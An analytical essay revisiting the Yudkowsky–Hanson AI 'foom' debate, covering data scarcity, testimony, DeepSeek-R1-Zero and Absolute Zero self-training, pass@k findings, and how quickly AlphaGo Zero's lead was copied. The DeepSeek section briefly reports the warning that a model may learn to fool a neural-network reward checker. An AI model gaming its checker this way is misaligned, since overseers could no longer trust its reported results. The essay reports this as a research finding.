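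Programming is the main exception, because code on the internet is the work itself. For most jobs the internet offers only descriptions and advice. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", Reed writes, meaning that founders have no public archive of finished fundraising work like the one programmers have for code. He compares current training to teaching AlphaZero with chess commentary instead of games. He also asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that progress would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most kinds of work are in that position now.

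Yudkowsky thought Hanson's side had to assume that the world contains facts even a very fast learner can't pick up quickly. Reed also gives a reason why it might. Nobody has written these facts down, and some don't exist until people act. For example, even a very fast learner can't look up how many customers will want a new product at a given price, because the customers haven't decided yet.

### Whether ten thousand examples would be enough

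Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had described a way around this problem a year earlier. She was debating the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). Narayanan argued that AI will often have to learn inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can develop. Cotra answered that AI companies hope skills will transfer from fields where data is easy to get. An AI that has practised video games ten million times might then need only 10,000 real examples, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer.

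This is a good reply to the claim that most fields lack data, because 10,000 examples are much easier to collect than ten million. A laboratory could pay a hundred lawyers to record a hundred cases each, without first selling its AI to law firms. But the examples have to be the right kind. If a merger negotiation takes six months, 10,000 of them take 5,000 years of negotiating in total, and a recording of someone else's negotiation doesn't show what would have happened if the AI had made a different offer. For tasks like that, Reed's argument still has force even if transfer works as well as Cotra suggests.

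Reed also responds to the idea that AI could learn on the job as quickly as a person. He doubts that researchers in an isolated laboratory could tell whether one learning method was better than another without a varied set of real problems to try them on. That seems too strong. They could test a method on games, languages or programming tools that were new to the AI, and a method that did well on all of them would probably be of some use elsewhere. A trainee lawyer needs far fewer than ten million cases, which shows that fast learning is possible. But the trainee has also spent more than twenty years dealing with other people, and nobody knows how much of the speed comes from that.

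The essay's weakest part is its account of how much data is missing, which Reed admits is partly a guess. He is also too quick to say that AI gets good only at what it practises, since the mathematics experiments produced real gains in science and programming. But those experiments started from models already trained on a great deal of text about both subjects, so the results are consistent with his view that a lack of suitable text holds AI back in other fields.

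Some evidence supports his doubts about simulation. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that an automatic marker had accepted. If such errors are common in programming, where tests are easy to write, they are likely to be worse in fields such as running a restaurant.

Cotra and Narayanan agreed on what would help settle the matter. Narayanan said that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his speed limit. He thought the most persuasive experiment would be to take a practical skill, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, and develop it mostly in a laboratory. Outsiders would find such a result hard to check, because they don't know what a company has already trained its model on. Cotra had looked for a reproducible way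 to measure how quickly models learn something new and had not found a good one.

### As broad as the economy

Hanson's standard is stricter than any of these tests because it requires beating the rest of the world at tasks as varied as those in its economy. He suggested to AI Impacts that one way to measure AI progress might be to track how many American jobs machines have taken over. This would avoid some of the problems with benchmarks, since an employer who replaces a worker needs the whole job done, including the parts nobody thought to test.

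By 2026 the leading language models were far closer to this scope than AlphaGo Zero was. A single model could write software, answer medical questions and plan a journey. But the best measurements of their abilities cover only a small part of the economy. METR noted in 2025 that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that its nine benchmarks mostly left out.

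Even in fields that benchmarks cover well, a long time horizon doesn't mean AI can do the job. METR explains that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new employee or outside contractor could do in a day than to what someone who knows the organisation could do. An experienced employee knows, for example, why the company dropped a supplier and which customer pays late.

Hanson's standard is also relative, and a skill that everyone can buy gives nobody an advantage. Narayanan made this point about running a company, where success means doing better than competitors, who could use copies of the same AI. Cotra agreed that the standard would keep rising, but expected that people who ran companies without AI advice would no longer be able to compete.

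## Whether most knowledge has to come from other people

AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go well through practice, but many things can't be learned that way. In October 2017 a LessWrong commenter called entirelyuseless made this objection under Yudkowsky's essay, writing that most of what people know comes from other people. If you ignore everything you have heard and read, you can't deduce facts about China from your own experience, unless (as the commenter later added) you are Chinese or have been there. The commenter argued that any general AI will be in the same position, so most of its knowledge will have to come from human testimony. Go is different because a player can work out everything from the board and the moves.

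A general AI might need people to tell it nearly everything and still absorb it all within weeks. The commenter did not claim that learning from other people is slow. So the objection supports Hanson only if AI has trouble absorbing what people know, or if it needs a lot of knowledge that nobody can tell it.

### What counts as testimony

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything that people tell one another in speech or writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces much of our knowledge of history, science and politics to testimony. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, asks whether we know anything without help from others. Most people believe that the earth is round because someone told them, and you can learn even your own birthday only from other people.

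Someone who sees rain through a window learns by observation. Someone who knows that today is Sunday and that the bakery closes on Sundays can deduce that it is closed. A cyclist learns to balance by practice, trying something and observing the result. Someone who learns by testimony relies on what another person has observed, deduced or learned by practice.

Philosophers disagree about whether testimony is a basic source of knowledge or reduces to perception, memory and inference, as when a traveller trusts a timetable only because earlier timetables were right. But according to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most people on both sides agree that testimony is important and may be the only way to know as much as we do. The objection to Yudkowsky therefore doesn't depend on which side is right. However, if a reader needs independent reasons to trust a writer, a machine that learns from the web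 has to compare sources, and it should count ten pages that copied the same mistake as one source.

Lipton's examples describe how people actually learned things, which may not be the only way to learn them. Most Go players learn corner sequences from books and teachers, but AlphaGo Zero found many of them by itself. The objection is strongest for facts that no one could learn except from other people.

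### What a mind could work out alone

A domain is closed if a set of rules determines every fact in it, so anyone with the rules and enough computing power can work out those facts. It is open if some of its facts depend on events that the rules do not determine. Many domains lie in between.

| Question | What determines the answer | What a mind working alone would need |
|---|---|---|
| The best move in a Go position | The rules | Computing power |
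| Whether a theorem follows from given axioms | The axioms and the rules of logic | Computing power, with no limit known in advance |
| The shape of a protein | Mainly its chemical sequence and the laws of physics | Exact physics and enormous computing power, or measurements |
| The date of a treaty | A decision that people once made | A record or a witness |
| A client's unwritten preferences | The client's tastes and circumstances | A chance to ask the client or watch what the client chooses |

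Mathematics is nearly as self-contained as Go, but people choose the axioms and decide which theorems are interesting. A machine that knew nothing of those choices might prove many true statements that interest no one.

Protein folding is harder to classify. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, and their order largely determines the shape it folds into, so in principle one could calculate the shape from physics. In practice, DeepMind's AlphaFold depended on other people's work, because it learned to predict shapes from examples that laboratories had measured over decades.

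The treaty is a clearer case. Suppose a historian knows only that two countries signed a treaty in the past hundred years. There are about 36,500 possible days, so finding the right one can take up to 16 yes-or-no answers (2¹⁶ is 65,536). Thinking faster doesn't reduce that number. The historian might narrow the range by recalling when the two countries were at war, but that fact also came from records. But anyone with the right document can read the date in a second.

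A client's preferences are not in any document. A couple who hire an architect may not know that they dislike open shelves until they see a drawing of their kitchen. However clever the architect is, he can't deduce this, but he can ask them or show them several drawings.

### Yudkowsky's advance reply

Yudkowsky described accumulated human knowledge as Hanson's "bulwark" against rapid AI gains in several domains at once. After AlphaGo Zero, he thought it could prevent such gains only if many facts are hard to learn even for a very fast thinker and AI can't quickly absorb them from the people who already know them. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption."

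Both conditions have to hold. An AI doesn't need people to tell it facts that are easy to discover, and it doesn't have to rediscover facts if it can quickly absorb what people have recorded.

Yudkowsky compares AlphaGo Zero's three days of training with the centuries people needed to develop their knowledge of Go. The comparison is evidence about the speed of thought in a closed domain, but it doesn't show how quickly a machine could learn a fact such as the date of a treaty without a record of it.

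The testimony objection supports the first condition but weakens the second. People learn so much from others because being told is quick. A student can read in an afternoon about a discovery that took a scientist twenty years. If testimony saves people so much time, it would probably also save time for a machine that can understand it.

### What language models absorbed

A machine can read far more than a person can. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the Chinese company pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books. If a token is about three quarters of a word, that is 11 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 250,000 years to read them, while developers pretrain such models in months.

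Language models have therefore refuted the second condition for most of what people have written down, though they don't absorb all of it reliably. DeepSeek's R1, which the company built from this base model, answered only 30 per cent of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The test is hard because its makers chose questions that an earlier model had answered wrongly, but the answers are published facts.

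The first condition still holds, because language models learned the facts about China by reading them, not by discovering them. They depend on testimony at least as much as people do. A child learns that water is wet by touching it, but a model trained only on text has to learn even that from what people wrote.

The remaining obstacles to rapid AI gains are mostly the ones Reed pointed to, unwritten knowledge and facts that nobody knows yet. An AI can collect unwritten knowledge by asking many people at once. A system that talks to a million clients a day could learn their tastes that quickly, if they were willing to answer. But some unknown facts take time to discover, and running more copies of the AI doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Such facts are a stronger obstacle than the need for testimony in general, but nobody has measured how many of them an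 AI would need.

### Reasoning without worked examples

Recorded knowledge includes methods as well as facts, and AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could find good methods for Go without copying any. DeepSeek tried something similar with mathematics and programming, training DeepSeek-R1-Zero from its V3-Base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of how to reason.

In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program checked the final answers in mathematics, and ran test cases on the code. The model also earned a reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer. The training method, called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

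$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has A = 1.73 and each wrong one has A = −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

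DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The model's score rose from 15.6 per cent before training to 77.9 per cent after, or 86.7 per cent when it answered each question several times and gave the most common answer. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0 per cent, the figure in the first version of DeepSeek's paper, instead of 77.9. Over the whole training run the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, close to the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.

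During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. DeepSeek then built R1, whose answers were easier to read, and first trained it on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning. The human examples didn't help much with mathematics. An early version of R1 scored only 59.0 per cent on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. After further reinforcement learning, the final R1 scored 79.8 per cent, only slightly better than R1-Zero. On a Chinese olympiad, R1 scored 78.8 per cent, below R1-Zero's 88.1.

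AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero had very different starting points, which weakens the support these results seem to give Yudkowsky. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights. That works in Go because even a game between two random players has a winner, so the program can learn something from its first game. A language model with random weights would write gibberish and never earn a reward for answering a mathematics question correctly. R1-Zero could learn because its base model already solved some of the problems.

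It could do that because of what people had written. DeepSeek notes that the pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, with many examples of reasoning, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may also have learned indirectly from other AI systems.

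The method also needs a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek had none for tasks such as writing, and it warns that a model may learn to fool a neural-network checker. For these tasks, DeepSeek used examples prepared by people and much less reinforcement learning. As a result, R1 followed instructions better, scoring 83.3 per cent on one test compared with 46.6 per cent for R1-Zero.

### Tasks a model sets itself

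DeepSeek still had to collect the questions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed this human contribution by having a language model write its own exercises. Each exercise consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model tries to work out one of the three from the others, by predicting the output, finding an input that would produce a given output, or writing a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the programs to check the results.

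The model also earns a reward for setting useful exercises. If it solves an exercise in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for having set it is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model earns a reward of 0.75 for setting an exercise that it solves in two of eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it solves in seven. It earns nothing for an exercise that it always or never solves. This encourages it to set exercises that are hard for it but still solvable, much as AlphaGo Zero always had an opponent of its own strength.

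Zhao and colleagues started with several pretrained models and gave them only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. One of the models was a programming version of Qwen with 7 billion weights. After training, its average score on standard tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent in mathematics and from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent in programming. The average of its two final scores, 50.4, was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had practised on 57,000 problems chosen by people. But models that had practised on human mathematics problems still did better at mathematics, and the best scored 45.8.

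The name "Absolute Zero" is misleading, because this method also starts from a model that has learned from human text:

| System | Starts from | Who sets the tasks | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Random weights | The program, by playing itself | The rules of Go |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens | DeepSeek, which collected the questions | Known answers and test cases |
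| Absolute Zero | A pretrained Qwen or Llama model | The model | A Python interpreter |

The gains depended heavily on the starting model. When Zhao and colleagues used Llama, a Meta model of similar size, its mathematics score rose only from 3.4 to 6.8 per cent, far below the 23.9 per cent that the Qwen model had scored before practising on exercises it generated. Among the Qwen programming models, the bigger ones improved more. So practice added most to the models that had already learned most from their training text.

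### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, then

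$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical example, a base model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its average score is 1 per cent with one attempt at each problem and 92 per cent with 256. Training then raises its chance on the first problem to 60 per cent and lowers its chance on the second to zero. Its average score rises to 30 per cent with one attempt, but can't exceed 50 per cent with 256. Training has made the model much more useful, even though it can now solve fewer problems.

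Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had answered 25 very difficult problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used sound reasoning.

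They concluded that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, and that its abilities are "bounded by the base model". But models that imitated a stronger model gained new ways of reasoning. On this evidence, learning from another mind added more than solitary practice did, as one would expect from the testimony objection.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, in which the order of the problems matters. The new strategies that Cheng and colleagues found after training may also support this view. Yue and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning may be able to add abilities. They note that it has discovered new strategies in games, and suggest that longer training and more interaction with an environment might do the same for language models.

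The line between a new ability and an old one is also not sharp. Yue and colleagues admit that a program picking words at random would eventually write a correct proof, given an astronomical number of attempts. By the same reasoning, a random Go player could already play like a champion, although the chance of picking one particular sequence of 100 moves, with 250 legal choices for each, is about 1 in 10²⁴⁰. Nobody would say that AlphaGo Zero's training only brought out an existing ability. R1-Zero's base model solved about one AIME problem in six at the first attempt, so its training had much less to add than AlphaGo Zero's did.

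Training can matter a great deal even when it adds nothing new. A model that finds a proof once in 256 attempts is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt was right. If training makes the model succeed most of the time, it can use that proof as a step in a longer one. The result of Yue and colleagues therefore does not rule out rapid gains, but it suggests that the gains from the training they studied depended on what people had already written.

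### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI will soon learn mainly from the results of its own actions rather than from human text. They think that AI has already used up most of the high-quality human data, or soon will, and that imitation can't produce discoveries that people haven't made. For example, an AI that had learned only from the thinkers of 300 years ago would explain the physical world with Newton's mechanics, and it would have to run experiments to get any further.

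Their example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started by learning from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more, using a program that checks each step. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024.

Outside mathematics, Silver and Sutton want AI agents to learn over months or years from measurable results. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from its student's exam results. They count interaction with people as experience too, remarking that a dog learns entirely from experience, some of it with humans. An AI that asks a client what he wants, or watches him reject a design, is also learning from experience. On this broad definition, testimony is one kind of experience, and the programme conflicts less with the 2017 objection than its name suggests.

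Silver and Sutton also say that AlphaGo Zero and other earlier programs mastered simulations with precise rewards but did not make the step to the real world, where goals are many and vague. They expect the new agents to succeed there because the real world offers plenty of measurements to learn from. But they accept that the world limits how fast agents can learn from it, since a new drug, for example, still needs trials that take time. They call this limit a possible "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

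Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build such agents. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises his "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent therefore has to keep correcting what it has learned. If he is right, a laboratory can't simulate the world well enough to teach an AI everything in isolation. This supports the first condition of the bulwark, although Sutton thinks current AI relies too much on people.

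Silver has a more radical plan for his new London company, Ineffable Intelligence. He wants a system that discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" for itself, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. In the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and a system that learns for itself to a renewable source. One of his investors describes the approach in Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system". Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company has chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing power. In September 2026, Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence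 adds six "cofounders"*, put the company's value at $5 billion.

The plan is a direct test of how far AlphaGo Zero's method can go. The method is most likely to work for closed questions, and perhaps for the laws of nature, which an agent could test in simulations or experiments. Silver's earlier program MuZero learned to play games without being told the rules, but it still practised in simulators that enforced them. An agent can't learn from a simulator when two countries signed a treaty unless someone has put the date into it. A system that started without human data would still have to learn such facts from people before it could do most jobs. It might learn them very quickly once it understood language, but it would have to learn the language from people too.

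### Machines as libraries

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, doubt that language models are developing into minds. They compare the models with writing, print, libraries and markets, which let people use what others know. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product, though none of them knows all of it. A language model similarly summarises an enormous amount of text. In their view, someone who asks a model for help with a job application letter is really dealing with the thousands of earlier applicants who wrote such letters.

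They think these models succeed mainly because of the training text, the people who rate the models' answers and the users, and only secondarily because of the algorithms. This is close to Hanson's view that ability depends mostly on content. They add that imitation would be pointless without innovation, and that people innovate by testing their beliefs against the world, which language models don't do. They expect the models to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in new ones, and they don't expect larger models to change this. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi go further and call it a category error to see large models as future agents with motives of their own.

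Silver and Sutton agree with Farrell and colleagues that imitation alone has limits, but disagree about how close AI is to overcoming them. Farrell and colleagues concede that an artificial system could in principle discover truths for itself, as human brains do, but they wrote in 2025 that existing systems were very far from doing so.

The library comparison fits pretraining better than the training that follows. R1-Zero got better at mathematics by attempting problems and checking its answers, which a library can't do. Farrell and colleagues say that language models have no conception of truth and falsity. Even if they are right, R1-Zero's training rewarded correct answers whether or not they resembled human writing. However, the findings of Yue and colleagues suggest that much of what the model gained was already there from pretraining, and that the later training only made it easier to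 find.

The comparison is more convincing for facts that no program can check. A language model asked about a village in China can only combine what people have written about it. If nobody has mentioned that the bridge there collapsed last week, the model will describe the bridge as still standing, and thinking for longer won't correct the error. An agent with a camera or a telephone could find out, but only by looking at the bridge or asking someone who lives there.

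## Whether the leader depends on a market, and how long a lead lasts

If an AI has to learn most things from other people, its developer may have to pay for some of that knowledge. This is part of what Yudkowsky meant by a market ecology, the last of the three properties he found in Hanson's view. The phrase combines the claim that a leading AI needs inputs from many firms, such as chips, money and data, with the claim that one firm's discoveries soon reach the others.

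Whether a leader depends on a market doesn't determine how long its lead lasts. An AI laboratory could buy from hundreds of firms and still keep an important discovery to itself for years, just as a restaurant can buy the same ingredients as its rivals and be the only one in town with a certain recipe. DeepMind needed no supplier of Go components to build AlphaGo Zero, yet other teams soon built similar programs from its published description.

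The leader's advantage is therefore limited mainly by how fast discoveries spread. Suppliers also limit it, but less directly. They usually sell to the leader's rivals as well, so a better chip improves everyone's AI. A firm that depends on suppliers also can't grow very fast in secret, because it has to order more from them, and they can refuse.

### Whether AIs could trade what they learn

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (December 2008), Yudkowsky summarised the future he thought Hanson expected. Many AIs would each match or exceed people in one field, but no single AI would be more capable than a person overall. The AIs would trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy would speed up together.

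Yudkowsky doubted that such specialists could exist. Human abilities depend on many parts of the brain passing information to one another, much as a finished product depends on a chain of factories. He thought an AI with humanlike skill at biology research but at nothing else would be like a world economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. On this view, much of the exchange that Hanson expected between AIs would happen inside each one.

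He also thought AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. A programmer in 2008 could get a database of chess games, but could not buy another program's understanding of chess and plug it in. Even two AIs with identical code would have trouble if each saw its first apple separately and built further ideas on its own concept of an apple, because their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Trade would be harder still between AIs with different designs, and he expected the difficulty to grow as AIs became more sophisticated, before eventually falling. Cheap computing would also make trade less useful, since each AI could learn from the raw data on its own.

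Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to improvements, arguing that an AI can change its own code more easily than it can sell the change to an AI written differently. He made an exception for general algorithms, which might be well worth selling. But a buyer would have to understand AI theory to install one, and he thought that AIs with that understanding would already be close to a foom. So if AI designs stayed as incompatible as they were in 2008, an AI's improvements would stay with it, as would the further gains they made possible.

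Hanson replied on 6 December in *Shared AI Wins* that designs would not stay incompatible. He argued that most new technologies begin in many forms, some of which disappear, such as steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail tubes. As people learn what works, they settle on standards, and competitors then make smaller changes around them. He thought AI researchers ignored compatibility because they wanted to write papers, and that commercial developers would try much harder to share. In his view, loners who start from scratch rarely beat a group that shares its improvements.

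The next day Hanson described a community of AI developers with real customers, common standards and shared content. If AIs improved mostly by accumulating content, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the rest. He thought twenty deep insights that each doubled a lone project's effectiveness would be nowhere near enough, even though together they would make it about a million times (2²⁰) more effective.

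Yudkowsky answered that it is easier to argue that AIs won't outrun one another than that they won't outrun humans as a group, a weak point he said Hanson had left out. He compared people in such an economy to a country that nobody can invest in. Hanson thought AIs would protect the laws and property rights that kept peace among themselves, and would find it hard to get rid of humans without damaging those institutions. Even if a market prevents a foom, people may still be in danger, and the two disagreed about how much.

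### A review after fifteen years

In 2023 the LessWrong writer 1a3orn checked the debate's predictions in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. To avoid choosing favourable quotations, 1a3orn used only the collected debate, and only predictions on which strong evidence had arrived since 2008. 1a3orn worded each prediction so that Yudkowsky agreed with it and Hanson disagreed, then judged which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

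| Prediction | Who did better, according to the review |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, though both men were very unsure |
| AIs won't easily exchange learned content | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project won't help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
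| Human content matters little if the architecture is right | Unclear |
| Simple architectures will work well in many fields | Unclear, and Yudkowsky may not have predicted it |

1a3orn was firm that the people who built AIs were trading with each other all the time. Developers had settled on neural networks and largely on the Transformer, so one improvement to the Transformer could help with speech recognition, translation and image analysis. They also routinely took a network that someone else had trained on text or images and adapted it to a new task. The AIs themselves did not yet act independently enough to trade.

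In the review, 1a3orn judged Hanson the narrow winner overall, but accepted that a reader who gave enough weight to Cyc could call it a draw. 1a3orn also credited Hanson's method, because he had predicted standardisation from ordinary economics, while Yudkowsky had based his view of computing power on his own reading of human evolution.

A score of three to two is weak evidence. The two predictions about sharing also overlap, because both depended on whether designs would converge, so Hanson gets two points for what is nearly one success. 1a3orn also admitted to skimming parts of the book and possibly missing important statements.

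### Sharing a design and sharing what it has learned

Several commenters sided with Yudkowsky on learned content. One was surprised by how much developers throw away, since they mostly train each new system from scratch. Another said that exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed almost impossible, except by training one on the other's output.

1a3orn had cited a method that averages the weights of two networks. This can fail when the networks learn the same features but arrange them in a different order. In a small example that is not from the review, two networks recognise apples by roundness and redness. In the first network, one unit responds only to roundness, with weights (1, 0), and another only to redness, with weights (0, 1). The second network has the same units in the opposite order. Averaging gives every unit the weights (½, ½), so the merged network responds identically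 to a green apple and a red box. Yudkowsky gives a similar example of two minds that each invent a concept of an apple.

A commenter who defended the review replied that averaging does work for language models if they start from the same weights and share the early part of their training. The sceptic answered that this rules out most pairs of large models, because different companies train them separately.

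Developers can also join two networks without merging them. One commenter pointed to experiments that connected trained image and language models through a simple linear mapping, which converts the image model's internal numbers into inputs for the language model. The commenter expected a similar link to work between a model trained only on English and one trained only on Japanese, for less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train them. Another participant thought this would be impossible without building a new model. Neither cited an experiment on that case. 1a3orn suggested that few people had tried to connect language models because they had all been trained on much the same text, so each could add little to the others.

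Another commenter argued that the review had misread the prediction about improvements. The equivalent of an AI's source code in a neural network might be its weights rather than the Transformer design. If one model learned to reason better, that change to its weights would be useless to another company's model.

The objections are right about trained networks, but a rival can catch up without merging its network with the leader's. It can copy a published method or use distillation, which means training its own model on the leader's answers. A commenter noted in 2023 that hobbyists were already using distillation to pass on GPT-4's knowledge and behaviour to models based on Llama. So Hanson was right that gains would spread, although they spread more through papers, code and examples than through direct trade between minds. But distillation mostly helps a follower get closer to the leader,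 and it works only if the follower can obtain the leader's answers.

### How quickly others copied AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that, on Hanson's view, a single laboratory like DeepMind should not have pulled far ahead. AlphaGo Zero put DeepMind ahead, and the time others took to follow gives some idea of how long such a lead lasts.

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo Zero's code or trained weights, but outsiders rebuilt the program, as Tanksley and Wunsch (2019) describe in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*. According to the paper, attempts to copy the original AlphaGo had made little progress because it needed hundreds of thousands of expert games, which were hard to get. AlphaGo Zero needed none, which was the feature that most impressed Yudkowsky. This also made DeepMind's lead easier to erase, and outsiders soon began pooling their computers.

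In May 2018, about seven months after DeepMind's paper, Facebook released a copy called ELF OpenGo. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), it reached superhuman strength after two weeks of training on 2,000 GPUs. It beat top human players 20–0. The Chinese company Tencent built PhoenixGo, which won an international computer Go competition in 2018. *Learning to Play* notes that PhoenixGo's trained network is also available, so users can skip the training. Volunteers donated the computing time to train a third copy, Leela Zero.

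The copies could even share what they had learned. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) says that ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero networks are interchangeable, and that Leela Zero sometimes trained on data from stronger ELF networks, which probably sped up its learning. Yudkowsky had thought such exchanges between separate projects unlikely. They were easy here because both projects had copied the same design, as Hanson's argument about standards would suggest.

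The same paper introduced KataGo in February 2019, sixteen months after AlphaGo Zero. KataGo overtook ELF's final network after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs.

| Program | Reported training | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo | Two weeks on 2,000 GPUs | about 28,000 |
| KataGo, when it overtook ELF | 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs | 513 |
| KataGo, later networks | Further self-play | more than 15,000 |

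The GPU-days for KataGo come from Wang and colleagues. The first two rows differ by a factor of about 55, close to the fiftyfold reduction that KataGo's developer reported. Crazy Zero, by the French programmer Rémi Coulom, also became superhuman on limited hardware. One of his methods was to have the network predict which territory each player would end up with, so a finished game gave it feedback about the whole board, while AlphaGo Zero learned only who had won.

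Volunteers did much the same for chess. Tanksley and Wunsch describe Leela Chess Zero, which began soon after DeepMind published AlphaZero's chess results in December 2017. Anyone could download a program that played training games and sent them to a central server. After tens of thousands of games, the server trained a new network and distributed it if it was better than the old one. Leela beat its first human grandmaster in April 2018. In February 2019, about fourteen months after DeepMind's paper, it won a cup against the best conventional chess programs.

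These figures probably show how fast a lead disappears when conditions favour the followers, since DeepMind had explained its method in detail and stopped competing at Go. Tanksley and Wunsch estimate that releasing the code and weights as well would have cut the cost of copying by several orders of magnitude. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that published nothing could expect to keep its lead longer. Nobody outside DeepMind could play against AlphaGo Zero, so it isn't certain when the copies matched its strength.

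GPT-3 is a better comparison for general AI because it has many uses. In 2020 Kokotajlo was unsure whether it had put OpenAI far ahead, since specialised programs still beat it on many tests. A year later he judged that it had been "about a year or two ahead of everyone else" and that a rival had clearly surpassed it only recently. He called his estimate imperfect and noted that other companies might have kept better systems private.

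### What a year's lead is worth

A lead of about a year in each of these cases seems to support Hanson, but the value of a year depends on how fast the leader is growing. In a simple model, which neither man used, followers copy everything the leader does after a fixed delay. If the leader's output doubles every T months and the delay is L months, the leader's output exceeds a follower's by a factor of

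$$R = 2^{L/T}$$

If output doubles every twenty years, a one-year delay in copying the leader leaves followers with a gap of about 3.5 per cent. If it doubles every month, as Hanson thought a future economy might, the same delay puts the leader ahead by a factor of 4,096. Followers would then have to copy the leader within a week to keep the gap to about 17 per cent.

Hanson's position therefore requires copying to speed up roughly as much as growth does. Copying might speed up that much, because an AI could read a rival's paper and write the code within minutes. But the follower would still have to train the copy, and if that needed a new data centre, construction could take longer than the lead lasts. Secrecy would also matter more, because a six-month secret hardly affects an economy that takes twenty years to double but could decide the outcome in one that doubles every month.

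The model also assumes that the leader can keep growing at that speed while everyone else is behind. But a laboratory can't double its computing power every month unless the makers of chips and power equipment can keep up.

### What the leaders have to buy

Progress in AI has long depended on other industries. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* dates the rise of modern neural networks to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. Its developers mostly used known methods, but they wrote their code to run on GPUs, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. Nvidia had developed those chips for the mass market in video games, and no AI laboratory of the time could have funded their development alone.

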